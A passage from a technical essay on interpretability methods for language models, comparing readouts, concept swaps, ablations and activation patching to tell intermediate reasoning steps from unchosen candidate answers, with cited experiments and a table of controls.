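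Other results make a hidden answer less likely. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. If hidden answers caused this, the direction for "China" would have to contain all three, and the model would still have to select the one that fit the question, which is already close to using China as an intermediate step.

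The researchers also built directions for the bridges without using the J-lens. For each bridge, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, so no single question's answer should dominate the average. They then subtracted the average over all the bridges. As in the naming experiment, they split each direction into a J-lens part, which here explained roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the original J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the bridge's J-lens coordinates at their original values.

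The Gemma experiments suggest that a trace of the answer wouldn't be enough anyway. Zahedi and colleagues added the J-lens direction for a new capital to the activation at the final token, scaled to the length of the whole activation. This reliably produced the new capital only from layer 28 of 34 onward. The country swap worked best at layer 20 and changed the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length. The two edits were at different tokens, so the evidence is indirect.

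### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model computes the answer from the bridge, the bridge should appear at an earlier layer than the answer. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found that it often seems not to. They used Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a placeholder in another prompt and lets the model continue from there, so that the continuation shows what the activation contains. For questions with two, three or four hops, they recorded the earliest layer at which each entity became readable this way. They compared the first bridge, measured at the last token of the question's subject, with the final answer, measured at the last token of the question. The table gives their results for Llama 3-8B on questions it answered correctly.

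| Hops | Questions compared | Answer readable before the first bridge | Answer readable no later than the first bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

This doesn't show in the averages for two-hop questions, where the bridge became readable at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1, the expected order. For four-hop questions the order was reversed, with the answer readable at layer 4.2 on average and the bridge at layer 5.6.

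In a transformer, information moves only to higher layers and to later tokens. An answer at layer 4 of the last token can't depend on a bridge that first forms at layer 5 of an earlier token. So in the inverted cases, either the model found the answer by another route or Patchscopes missed the bridge in the lower layers. Patchscopes can also give mistaken readings. Liu and colleagues warn that activations from early layers can produce random text, which may happen to include a common country or city. When they kept only the outputs most similar to the question, the order for four hops stayed the same, but the gap narrowed to less than one layer.

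An answer that can be read from a model's activations may also have no effect on its output. Liu and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the subject. In GPT-J-6B, an older and weaker model, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than replacing those at the subject. In Llama 3-8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. The early answer therefore seems to have contributed to GPT-J's output but to have had little effect on Llama's.

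These results limit the timing comparison but don't refute it. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the 17% from successful swaps only. If a model reaches an answer without using the bridge, replacing the bridge should leave the answer unchanged, so the trial counts as a failure and is excluded. The 17% therefore applies to prompts on which the bridge mattered and doesn't measure how common those prompts are. The inverted cases might be among the 30 to 46% of swaps that failed, although nobody has looked for them in the Claude models.

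Models can also reach an answer without using the bridge. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "United States" merely because her name often appears near that country's. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, assembled 7,232 questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. They tested leading models of the time, counting only questions for which a model knew both facts separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered over 80% correctly without writing out the bridge when it was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, the researchers also detected country bridges more often than year bridges. This fits the idea that models use the bridges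 they form, but it is only a correlation.

### One name, used in some places and not in others

Zahedi and colleagues also tested the question about Dallas. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-3-4B-it answers "Austin" with 92% probability. The J-lens ranks "Texas" high at the "Dallas" token from layer 6. "Texas" is also the top word at the last token at layer 25, after which "Austin" replaces it.

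The edits suggest that the intermediate step is the "Texas" at the "Dallas" token rather than the one at the last token, even though the last token's reading comes just before the answer and at the position that produces it. Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the answer to "Sacramento" with a probability of 89%. Across a set of two-hop questions, swaps at the city's token could redirect 92 to 98% of answers, while the model made no use of the state or country at the answer position. "Texas" behaves like a by-product there. It may be a candidate answer, or attention may have copied it from "Dallas" along with more useful information.

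The result of a swap also depends on the layer where it is made. In the simpler task of naming a country's capital, swaps at the country's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because the relevant information had already moved to later tokens. A researcher who tried only layer 25 would wrongly conclude that the model never used the country.

A name can also be both a candidate output and an intermediate step at the same token. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on invented facts, each consisting of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Their two-hop questions give an entity and two relations. Up to the first relation, the input is identical to a one-hop question, which the model was trained to answer with the bridge, so the bridge is its leading candidate at that token.

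To test whether the model also used the bridge, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridge's representation at layer 5 with one from a different fact about the same entity. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, whereas replacing the representation with noise lowered accuracy. Because the answer might already have been present at the second relation, they also replaced what the model had computed there with the equivalent from a question that had a different answer. The right answer then had to come from the bridge representation they had put in.

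The same model failed on questions whose second fact had appeared in training only as a one-hop question. Its lower layers formed the bridge correctly, but its upper layers didn't combine it with the second relation. Two questions can start with the same entity and first relation even though the model can use the bridge in only one of them. Their activations at the first relation are identical because the second relation comes later in the text, so no readout at that token could distinguish a bridge the model uses from one it doesn't.

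### The language of a passage

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar contrast in Sonnet 4.5 by keeping a passage fixed and changing the task. They used eight passages, each in a language the text never named. For a Spanish passage, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
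| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The language's name appeared in the readouts at similar rates whether the model had to name the language, draw an inference from it, continue the text or detect a change. The swap redirected the answer on essentially every trial that required naming or inference, but had little effect when the model had to continue the text or detect a change.

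The same reading therefore had different causal roles. "Spanish" is the output itself when the model names the language, and an intermediate step when it names an author. When the model continues the passage, "Spanish" at the question tokens is a by-product. This last conclusion applies only to those tokens and doesn't imply that the model writes Spanish without representing the language at all, because the swap left the passage alone and the model could still detect its language there.

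In another experiment, the researchers tested information that the model could use without naming it. They took eleven passages with lines of a fixed width and swapped counts in the forties for counts in the sixties at every token. In one case, this changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when it had to report the length of a line, and from F to S when it had to give only the first letter of that number. Numbers appeared in the readout at even more positions for the first-letter question, although no number could be the answer. The readout therefore included an intermediate step that was not a candidate output.

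When the model only had to continue the text, it broke the lines at about the right width and no numbers appeared in the readout. The swap didn't move the line breaks, but this is weak evidence on its own because there was so little of either number to exchange. Still, the result shows that the model can use a quantity that the J-lens doesn't reveal.

### English words during work in other languages

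Readouts from models working in other languages often contain English words. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave LLaMA-2 models prompts with a single correct next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" (flower) into Chinese, where the answer is 花. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer. Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end.

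The model may translate "fleur" into English and then into Chinese, which would make "flower" an intermediate step. But "flower" could also be an unchosen candidate, since it is the right answer in the wrong language. Wendler and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the middle layers work with concepts that belong to no particular language. These concepts lie closer to the output directions for English words than to those for other languages. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text was in English. On this view, the logit lens shows "flower" because it is the output word closest to the concept.

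The repetition task fits this explanation. The model only had to repeat a word, not translate it, but for French, German and Russian the English equivalent still rose first. For Chinese, the word and its English equivalent rose together.

The logit lens alone can't show whether a concept is an intermediate step or a candidate answer, but swapping the concept for another can rule out that it is only a candidate. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the antonym of 小 (small). The model answered 大 (big), and its middle-layer readouts included the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to 长 (long). If the English words had only been competing with the Chinese answer, replacing them with other English words shouldn't have produced a new Chinese answer.

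The direction labelled "long" may represent a concept shared by both languages, so the swap doesn't establish Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that the model in some sense thinks in English. Fitting the J-lens on Chinese text instead of English can change the word it returns for the same activation, as He and colleagues found. The objection about hidden answers also applies, since the directions for "long" and 长 may overlap.

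English words with two meanings could provide a better test. "Light" can mean "not heavy" (轻 in Chinese) or "bright" (亮). Suppose a researcher swaps in "light" while the model computes the opposite of 重 (heavy). The swap should make the wrong meaning, 亮, more likely if the model works through the English word, but should make only 轻 more likely if it works through a shared concept of low weight.

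### Planned rhymes

In rhyming verse, a word that the model hasn't written yet can affect the words before it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night," and let it complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, the readout included "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they swapped the concept "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light".

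When the model wrote "coming", "fight" was only a possible later output, and another draw from the sampler could have taken the line elsewhere. But the change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the "fight" direction helped determine the current word. Attributing "coming" to the "fight" feature is therefore correct. A researcher who stopped the run at "coming" and dismissed "fight" as an unchosen candidate would have discarded one of the causes of that word.

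In this example, the direction for "light" might make "morning" more likely just because the two words often occur together, even if the model has no plan to end the line with "light". A researcher could check by swapping in "dawn", which is also associated with "morning" but doesn't rhyme with "night". If "morning" becomes just as likely, the association may be enough to explain the change.

The result also doesn't apply to every model whose activations contain a coming rhyme. Most of the models in Ma and Rui's study showed no sign of using the rhyme that was readable from their activations at the end of the first line. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Gurnee and colleagues read the activations at the start of the second line and changed the word's direction itself. But researchers still need a causal test in each model and at each position to tell whether the model uses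 a readable rhyme.

### A crossed design

Most of these experiments change both whether a word could be the output and whether the model needs it, or change only one of the two. The line-length experiment comes closest to separating them. The model needs the number both to report it and to give its first letter, but the number is a possible output only when the model reports it. The experiment has no case where the number could be the output but the model doesn't need it, which is the case most likely to produce a false attribution.

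The following design is hypothetical, and nobody is known to have run it. It varies the two conditions separately, using prompts of the form "Name either … or …". In each prompt, the researcher swaps "Texas" for "California".

| The two options | Output to explain | Could "Texas" be the output? | Does the output require it? | Predicted effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state that contains Dallas; the capital of that state | Austin | Yes | Yes | "Sacramento" replaces "Austin", and "California" replaces "Texas" |
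| The capital of the state that contains Dallas; the first letter of "Dallas" | Austin | No | Yes | "Sacramento" replaces "Austin" |
| The state that contains Dallas; the first letter of "Dallas" | D | Yes | No | "California" replaces "Texas", and "D" keeps its lead over other letters |
| The last letter of "Dallas"; the first letter of "Dallas" | D | No | No | None |

The researcher should compare logits before the model samples a token, so that the comparison includes both options regardless of which one it samples. The logit for "D" should be compared with those for other letters, so that any change in competition from the state names cancels out.

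The same analysis applies to the readouts. Suppose the J-lens scores for "Texas" at the last token are 9, 6, 5 and 2, in the order of the table. Being a possible output then adds 3 to the score on average, since (9 + 5)/2 − (6 + 2)/2 = 3. Being needed adds 4, since (9 + 6)/2 − (5 + 2)/2 = 4. A score of 5 or 6 from a single prompt would be hard to interpret, because the 5 comes from a candidate that the output doesn't need and the 6 from a needed step that couldn't be the output. The swap separates these cases because it changes "Austin" but not "D".

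The prompts in the first and third rows are identical up to and including the first "Dallas", which makes their activations at that token identical too. The readout there can't distinguish the two prompts, so only an intervention could show that the model goes on to use "Texas" in one and not in the other.

To make the results easier to interpret, the researcher should check the model's probabilities to confirm that "Texas" is a candidate in the first and third rows and not in the other two. The researcher should also try the swap at both "Dallas" and the last token, over a range of layers, and repeat it with random changes of the same size. Dallas is a convenient example for explanation but a poor one for the experiment, because "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur in the same texts and a model might connect them without using "Texas". Less familiar cities would reduce that risk. To test for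 a hidden answer, the researcher could add only the amount of "Sacramento" that comes with "California", at the same token and layer. If "Austin" remains the answer after that but not after the full swap, the hidden answer can't explain the change.

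## Removing or patching features without disturbing the candidates themselves

A swap replaces one concept with another, but many features have no obvious counterpart, so researchers often ablate them instead. But a feature found with a readout is a direction that makes some word more likely. If that word is the answer, ablating the direction lowers the answer's score, however the model arrived at the answer. If the word is a competitor, ablating the direction makes the answer more likely, even if the competitor had no role in computing the answer.

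Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" when asked to name a sport, and the readout just before the answer also ranked other likely sports highly. Deleting the ten strongest directions at that point would probably remove most of these sports and make the model name something else. This would confirm that the model needs a direction for "Soccer" to say "Soccer", but it would not explain why the model chose soccer over tennis.

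### An ablation that spares the likely outputs

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour depends on J-lens directions in general. At each token position, in each layer of a chosen range, they identified the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the activation's projection onto each. They left in place the directions for any token among the unmodified model's ten most likely outputs, so that the ablation would disrupt the model's reasoning and not its ability to state a result. They used three strengths of ablation, which covered different ranges of layers.

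The ablations significantly reduced accuracy on two-hop questions, which the unmodified model almost always answered correctly, and the strongest ablation reduced it to nearly zero. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they changed, the model's text was still fluent but no longer reflected something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

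They also ran the ablation on fourteen tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost no loss, even with the strongest ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical |
| Scores well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model | Two-hop questions, trivia, analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a Caesar cipher, writing sonnets |
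| Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its working | School mathematics problems, with and without written working |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse and classify text without these directions, but can't flexibly generate content that depends on what it has inferred. The exception for likely outputs may also explain part of this pattern. A sentiment or multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, so a list of ten tokens can protect them all. A translation or a sonnet has many more possible words, most of which the model won't write until several tokens later, so the ablation may delete directions the model needs to write them.

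The length of translations can't explain everything, because worked mathematics solutions and answers extracted from a passage can also be many tokens long. A researcher could test this explanation by sparing the top 100 tokens instead of the top 10. If performance recovered on translation but not on two-hop questions, the loss in translation would have come mainly from deleting outputs.

### Checking for general damage

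Accuracy may also fall just because the ablation damages the activation. The usual control is to remove random directions, and Gurnee and colleagues included a version of this for the middle of their three strengths. In a stream of 1,600 numbers, ten random directions contain on average 10/1,600 of the vector's squared length, or about 0.6%. Ten directions chosen because they are strongly active will usually contain more. Removing random directions may therefore do no harm only because it changes the activation so little.

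In a related experiment, researchers asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness and ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions in the first third of the workspace layers. This greatly reduced experiential language in Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while other changes of the same size left it near its usual level.

Controls of equal size can also weaken a claim. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) found that when models process multiple-choice prompts, the activations at different tokens vary in the fewest independent ways at a layer part-way through the model, which he calls the bottleneck. When he kept only the strongest quarter of these patterns of variation at that layer, two open-weight models became 7.2 percentage points less accurate at choosing the letter of the right answer. But random changes of equal size often did similar harm. His ablation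 affected behaviour more than every control in only 2 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and amount removed.

### What a list of likely tokens misses

Exempting the ten most likely output tokens from ablation does not protect their synonyms or translations. When Sonnet 4.5 gave 大 (big) as the antonym of 小 (small), its readout also contained the English word "big". If its ten most likely outputs were all Chinese, this ablation would delete "big". A wrong answer could then mean that "big" was an intermediate step, or that it was part of how the model represents the answer.

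The list also omits words the model will write later. In the couplet about the soldier, "fight" could be detected inside the model at the start of the second line, where it was probably not among the ten most likely next words. Deleting it there might well change the rhyme, but that would show only that the researcher had removed a future output.

Answers that span several tokens cause a similar problem. The J-lens has one direction for each token, so "García Márquez" has no direction of its own. Just before the name, the list might protect the name's first token while the ablation removes the directions for later ones.

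A researcher can extend the list with translations and likely later words, as when marking the candidates in a readout. But a longer list makes the opposite error more likely, that of sparing a concept the model uses as an intermediate step. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" may be among the ten most likely outputs at a position where the model also uses it to reach the answer. The ablation then leaves "Texas" in place, the model still answers "Austin", and the researcher wrongly concludes that the answer didn't depend on the state.

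It helps to run the ablation twice, once sparing "Texas" and once removing it, and to measure the logit of "Austin" minus that of another capital, such as "Sacramento". Removing "Texas" as a competitor raises the probability of both capitals but doesn't by itself change the difference between their logits. If the difference falls, the Texas direction probably helped the model choose the right capital, unless it overlapped with the direction for "Austin".

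### Removing a feature that overlaps with the answer

Removing a feature can lower a likely output's score even when the researcher spares that output's direction, because the two directions can overlap. Suppose the answer's direction is (1, 0), the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 2). Each score is the dot product of the activation with the direction, so the answer scores 3 and the feature scores 3.4. Removing the activation's projection onto the feature subtracts 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.96, −0.72) and reduces the answer's score to 0.96.

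To avoid this, the researcher can remove only the part of the feature's direction that is at right angles to the answer's direction. Here that part is (0, 1), and removing it leaves (3, 0), so the answer's score stays at 3. If the model still changes its answer, it is more likely that later layers were using the feature.

However, this milder ablation leaves some of the feature in place, lowering its score only from 3.4 to 1.8. If the answer doesn't change, later layers may be using what remains. Protecting more candidates leaves more of the feature in place, and if the feature's direction is a combination of the candidates' directions, the ablation removes nothing.

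### Patching from a matched prompt

An ablation can produce an activation that the model would never produce itself. Activation patching reduces this risk by taking the replacement activation from the model's run on another prompt, called the source prompt. If the output changes, the replaced activation contained information that affects the output.

The source prompt determines what information a patch can carry. If it differs from the prompt being patched in several ways, the patch may carry any of those differences. A source prompt meant to change only one candidate should replace it with another of the same number of tokens, in the same position, and be identical otherwise.

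Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched in activations from the same multiple-choice question with its options reordered, so that the right answer was A in one version and B in the other. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions, and patched the activation at the last token, one layer at a time.

In Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 layers, the patch had its decisive effect at layer 24. From that layer on, the model gave the source prompt's letter. The effect was traced to a single attention head in that layer. Attention in layers 26, 27 and 29 then increased the chosen letter's lead over the others. The MLPs mostly raised the logits of all four letters together, and a comparison of A with B would largely miss this shared support.

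Reordering the options changes both the position and the letter of the right answer. To hold the position fixed, Wiegreffe and colleagues also patched between a prompt with options labelled A, B, C and D and one with options labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4. The decisive layer was then 29. They suggest that layer 24 may represent the position of the answer, and layer 29 the label at that position. If so, a researcher who only reordered the options could mistake a position feature for a feature of the letter A.

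They also found candidates that the prompt hadn't offered. When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, the logit lens showed Olmo giving noticeable probability to A, B, C and D before it switched abruptly to the correct labels at layer 29. The familiar letters might be by-products of habit, or the model might use "A" to represent the first option and then convert it to "Q". Swapping the letters could help distinguish these possibilities. If replacing "A" with "B" before layer 29 changed the final answer from "Q" to "Z", "A" would be an intermediate step.

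### Replacing one candidate's activations

Eliasof used patching to replace a single candidate. He rewrote one option in a multiple-choice question, keeping its position, token count and the rest of the prompt the same. He ran the model on the new prompt, saved the activations at the rewritten option, and copied them into the run on the original prompt. Then he compared how likely the model was to write the full text of the new option and of each original option.

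He tested Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets. For each case he measured a margin, the new option's average log-probability per token minus that of the best original option. Patching at the bottleneck raised this margin by 3.72 on average and made the new option the model's first choice in 9.9% of cases (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 18.1%).

The table shows how much more the patch raised the margin than each control did.

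| Control | Difference in margin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated option | 3.48 | 2.39 to 4.65 |
| An unrelated option from a question with the same answer label | 3.48 | 2.36 to 4.64 |
| Random noise of the same size | 3.67 | 2.47 to 4.92 |
| A randomised version of the option's activations | 3.61 | 2.44 to 4.86 |
| A patch of equal length in the question's context | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.96 |
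| A patch of equal length elsewhere in the instructions or context | 0.64 | 0.23 to 1.29 |

He compared each control separately for each model, dataset and type of replacement, and the interval was above zero in 70 of the 72 comparisons. The effect therefore depends on the content of the new option, not just on disturbing the activations or indicating a particular answer label.

The position controls make the result less impressive. The patch raised the margin by 3.72, but by only 0.49 more than a patch in the context did, which suggests that the patch in the context raised it by roughly 3. One possible explanation is copying, where patching information about a text into any part of the prompt makes the model more likely to write that text. Only the remaining 0.5 or 0.6 can be attributed to changing the candidate in its place among the options.

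The experiment also measures how a candidate's activations affect the model's preference for that candidate. To learn what an unchosen candidate B contributes to the chosen answer A, a researcher could replace B and measure the logit difference between A and a third candidate C. That difference should change if the model uses B to work out that A is better than C, and stay the same if B merely competes with A.

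Even this patch would leave some traces of the original B, because attention in the layers before the patch has already carried information about it to later tokens. Patching at an earlier layer leaves fewer traces but lets the replacement affect more of the model's subsequent computation.

### Supporting one option and eliminating the others

The same option can be an output under one instruction and an unchosen candidate under another. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a prompt, one asking for the correct option and the other for the incorrect options. They added a new, untrained token to the end of each prompt and swapped the activations at that token between the two versions. They made the instructions equally long so that the token was always in the same position.

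They tested Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B on general knowledge questions in English and medical questions in Chinese. The exchange raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and the instruction. It also increased the overlap between the questions the model answered correctly under one instruction and those it answered correctly under the other, by 1.2 to 5.3 points.

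Replacing the extra token's activation with zeros or random values changed the model's responses much more than exchanging it did. Exchanging the activations at the last ordinary token of the prompt barely changed the responses. When the researchers moved the extra token earlier in the prompt, over 95% of the outputs were incoherent or failed to answer the question. The effect therefore depends on both the content of the activation and its position.

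Exchanging the activation between the two prompts raised accuracy in both directions. If the activation had carried only the instruction to look for wrong options, inserting it into the other prompt should have lowered accuracy by making the model choose wrong options. The activation therefore seems to carry other information about the question that is useful under either instruction. But the exchange replaces the whole activation, so it can't show whether this information concerns the chosen option, the rejected ones or both. It supports a claim about the model's state as it begins to answer, but not about a feature for any single option.

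### Heads that lower the word they respond to

A component can respond strongly to a word and still make that word less likely. Suppose a feature is active because of an unchosen candidate B and subtracts 1 from B's logit. In the constructed case with logits of 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for the third candidate, removing this feature raises B's logit to 2.5. A's logit stays at 2.0, but its probability drops from 0.574 to 0.359. A researcher who calls this a "B feature" might classify it as working against A, although it raises A's probability by lowering B's logit.

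*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied a head of this kind in the Pythia models, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, one head at the last position directs 93% of its attention to the second "John", and its output lowers John's logit. Replacing that output with an average reduced Mary's lead over John by 2.66. Someone who looked only at the attention pattern might think the head was preparing the answer "John".

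They also examined earlier versions of the models, saved during training. After 2,000 steps, the same model chose the correct name, "Mary", over "John" only 32% of the time. The suppressing head was barely involved at that point, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John". The table shows the average logit for "Mary" minus that for "John" when the researchers replaced the activation at the second "John" across several layers.

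| Activation at the second "John" | After 2,000 steps | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.753 | 3.790 |
| From a prompt with a different name there | 0.200 | −0.333 |
| Random, with the same length | 0.167 | −0.336 |

The activation that favoured John early in training therefore favoured Mary by the end. Copying the suppressing head's final parameters into the early model raised the difference from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. So part of the reversal comes from a change in how the model uses information about John. A feature's name does not determine which output it supports, because that also depends on the components that read it.

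A patch from another prompt may introduce a competing candidate, such as "Alice", and weaken "John" by strengthening "Alice". Here, random replacements had almost the same effect as matched ones, so the change came from disrupting the original activation.

Dahiya and Blondin guarded against the same problem when they looked for the heads that favoured John in the early models. They replaced each selected head's output with its average over prompts containing many different pairs of names. This raised Mary's logit relative to John's by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. Because this difference can rise even when a third name overtakes Mary, they also measured Mary's lead over the higher of John and an unrelated name. That lead also rose on average in all three models, but the confidence interval for the 1B model included zero.

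To test whether the heads were copying a name, they changed only the information the heads read at the first mention of John. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name. This is stronger evidence than a high logit for "John", since a component could raise that logit without copying the name.

Copy suppression occurs when a component lowers a word that earlier components have promoted. The term comes from work by McDougall and colleagues (2024), on which Dahiya and Blondin build. Copy suppression is one way support for different candidates can interact. Jin (2024) describes another in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, from a study with Ortu and colleagues of how models handle facts and counterfactual statements. If a prompt falsely states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, for example, recalling the fact supports "Paris" while copying the prompt supports "Rome".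 The study traced how one mechanism comes to dominate by inspecting logits and modifying attention, and it identified attention positions that control the strength of certain mechanisms.

A researcher who removes or patches a component should measure the effect on each candidate's logit as well as on the difference between them. If removing a component makes "Paris" less likely relative to "Rome", the component may have raised the logit for "Paris" or lowered the logit for "Rome". The change in the difference alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

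### When later layers compensate

Backup heads are one example of self-repair, in which later layers make up for some of what an ablation removes. Copy suppression can have the same effect. Suppose earlier components give A a logit of 4, and a later head subtracts half of whatever they give, leaving a final logit of 2. Removing a feature that contributes 1 to the earlier logit reduces it to 3, and the later head then subtracts 1.5. A's final logit is 1.5, so removing a contribution of 1 lowers it by only 0.5.

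A researcher can detect this by holding the later head's output at its original value of −2. A's final logit then falls to 1, which shows the feature's full direct contribution. But holding every later component fixed would also block legitimate indirect effects. For example, the "spider" feature may affect the answer "8" only because later layers use it to look up the number of legs, and holding those layers fixed would make the feature appear to have no effect.

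A more selective control holds only the concept fixed. Gurnee and colleagues used it for the two-hop questions and for an experiment in which the model named an item from a category. In the naming experiment, swapping the part of a concept outside the J-lens directions had a small effect, perhaps because later layers computed the concept from the altered activation and wrote it back into the J-lens directions. The effect disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values at every layer and position.

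The equivalent for an ablation is to keep the removed feature at zero in all later layers. Ablating the ten strongest directions partly does this, because the procedure selects and removes directions again at each layer in its range. It therefore removes a concept again if the concept returns strongly enough within that range, but not if it returns in a later layer.

It is harder to judge how much compensation occurred when nothing is held fixed. After Dahiya and Blondin replaced the suppressing head in the fully trained models, accuracy was still 78% in the 160M model, 90% in the 410M model and 99% in the 1B model. Other components may have been contributing all along, or they may have changed in response to the replacement, and the accuracy figures are compatible with either explanation.

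### Choosing controls

No single control covers all these problems, and some controls work against each other. Sparing more candidates, for example, reduces the risk of deleting the answer but increases the risk of sparing an intermediate step. The last column gives a result that should make a researcher distrust the control.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
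| Spare the likely outputs | The ablation deleted the answer or a competitor | May protect an intermediate step that is also a candidate | The result changes when the list of spared tokens gets longer |
| Remove only the part at right angles to the candidates | The feature overlapped with a candidate | Leaves some of the feature in place | Later layers still respond to the feature |
| Make random changes of the same size | Any change of this size would have had the effect | Needs many random draws | The changes turn out to differ in size |
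| Patch from a prompt that differs in one candidate | The effect came from another difference between the prompts | Needs replacements of equal length | Patching a prompt with its own activations changes the output |
| Replace with an average over many prompts | The patch introduced a new competitor | The average may keep part of the feature | An unrelated candidate rises to the top |
| Patch the same content at another position | The content would have had the effect anywhere | The other position may have its own role | Random content at that position has an equally large effect |
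| Measure each candidate's logit separately | The feature lowered a competitor instead of raising the answer | Requires a list of candidates | All the logits move by the same amount |
| Keep the removed feature at zero in later layers | Later layers restored the feature | May delete a later output as well | The concept returns under another word or in another direction |

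## When the alternatives are answers or courses of action

Unchosen candidates can also be whole answers or courses of action, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or objecting to an instruction. No single logit measures how likely one of these is, because a deceptive reply can begin with many different tokens, most of which can also begin an honest reply. Researchers can instead estimate the likelihood of each by sampling many continuations of the same text and counting how often it occurs.

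### Resampling the answer at every token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use this idea to find the points at which a model's likely answer changes. They begin with one complete response. At each token position, they take up to ten of the model's most likely next tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%, and let the model write 30 continuations after each one. Another model then extracts the final answer from every continuation. The estimated probability of answer A at that position is:

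p(A) = sum over next tokens w of p(w) × (share of continuations after w that end in A)

Bigelow and colleagues also weight each continuation by its own probability, although likely continuations already turn up more often in a random sample.

Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.6 or "but" with probability 0.4. Continuations end in A 90% of the time after "so" and 20% of the time after "but". The probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for B. If the model draws "so", B's probability falls to 0.10. As in Shkolnikov's cases of deferred commitment, the activations before the draw can explain why A's probability was 0.62, but not why B's probability then fell.

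The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens of the response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At the next token the model wrote "Mia", and from then on nearly every continuation ended in "Mia Sara". The model's confidence was about 40% when measured at the first token and close to 100% at the last.

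How often such jumps occurred depended on the task. A statistical test found at least one jump in 63% of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names and in 43% of responses to general knowledge questions, but in none of the responses about coin flips. Some jumps occurred at tokens that seem unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis in a maths solution.

A researcher who read the activations only at the end of the response about the actress might find little trace of Robin Tunney, the right answer, and conclude that she had never been a candidate. Resampling would prevent this mistake, but it required about a million tokens for each response.

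### Steering while the answer is still open

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these resampled distributions with the effects of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards some output. They used Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small open-weight model, and four maths and science questions on which it gave its most common answer in only four to six of ten attempts.

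To build a direction for a target answer, they took the difference in average activations between 500 responses that ended in that answer and 500 that didn't. They then added the direction at a chosen token and every later one, and generated ten continuations. Steering success was the share of continuations that ended in the target answer, minus the answer's probability without steering.

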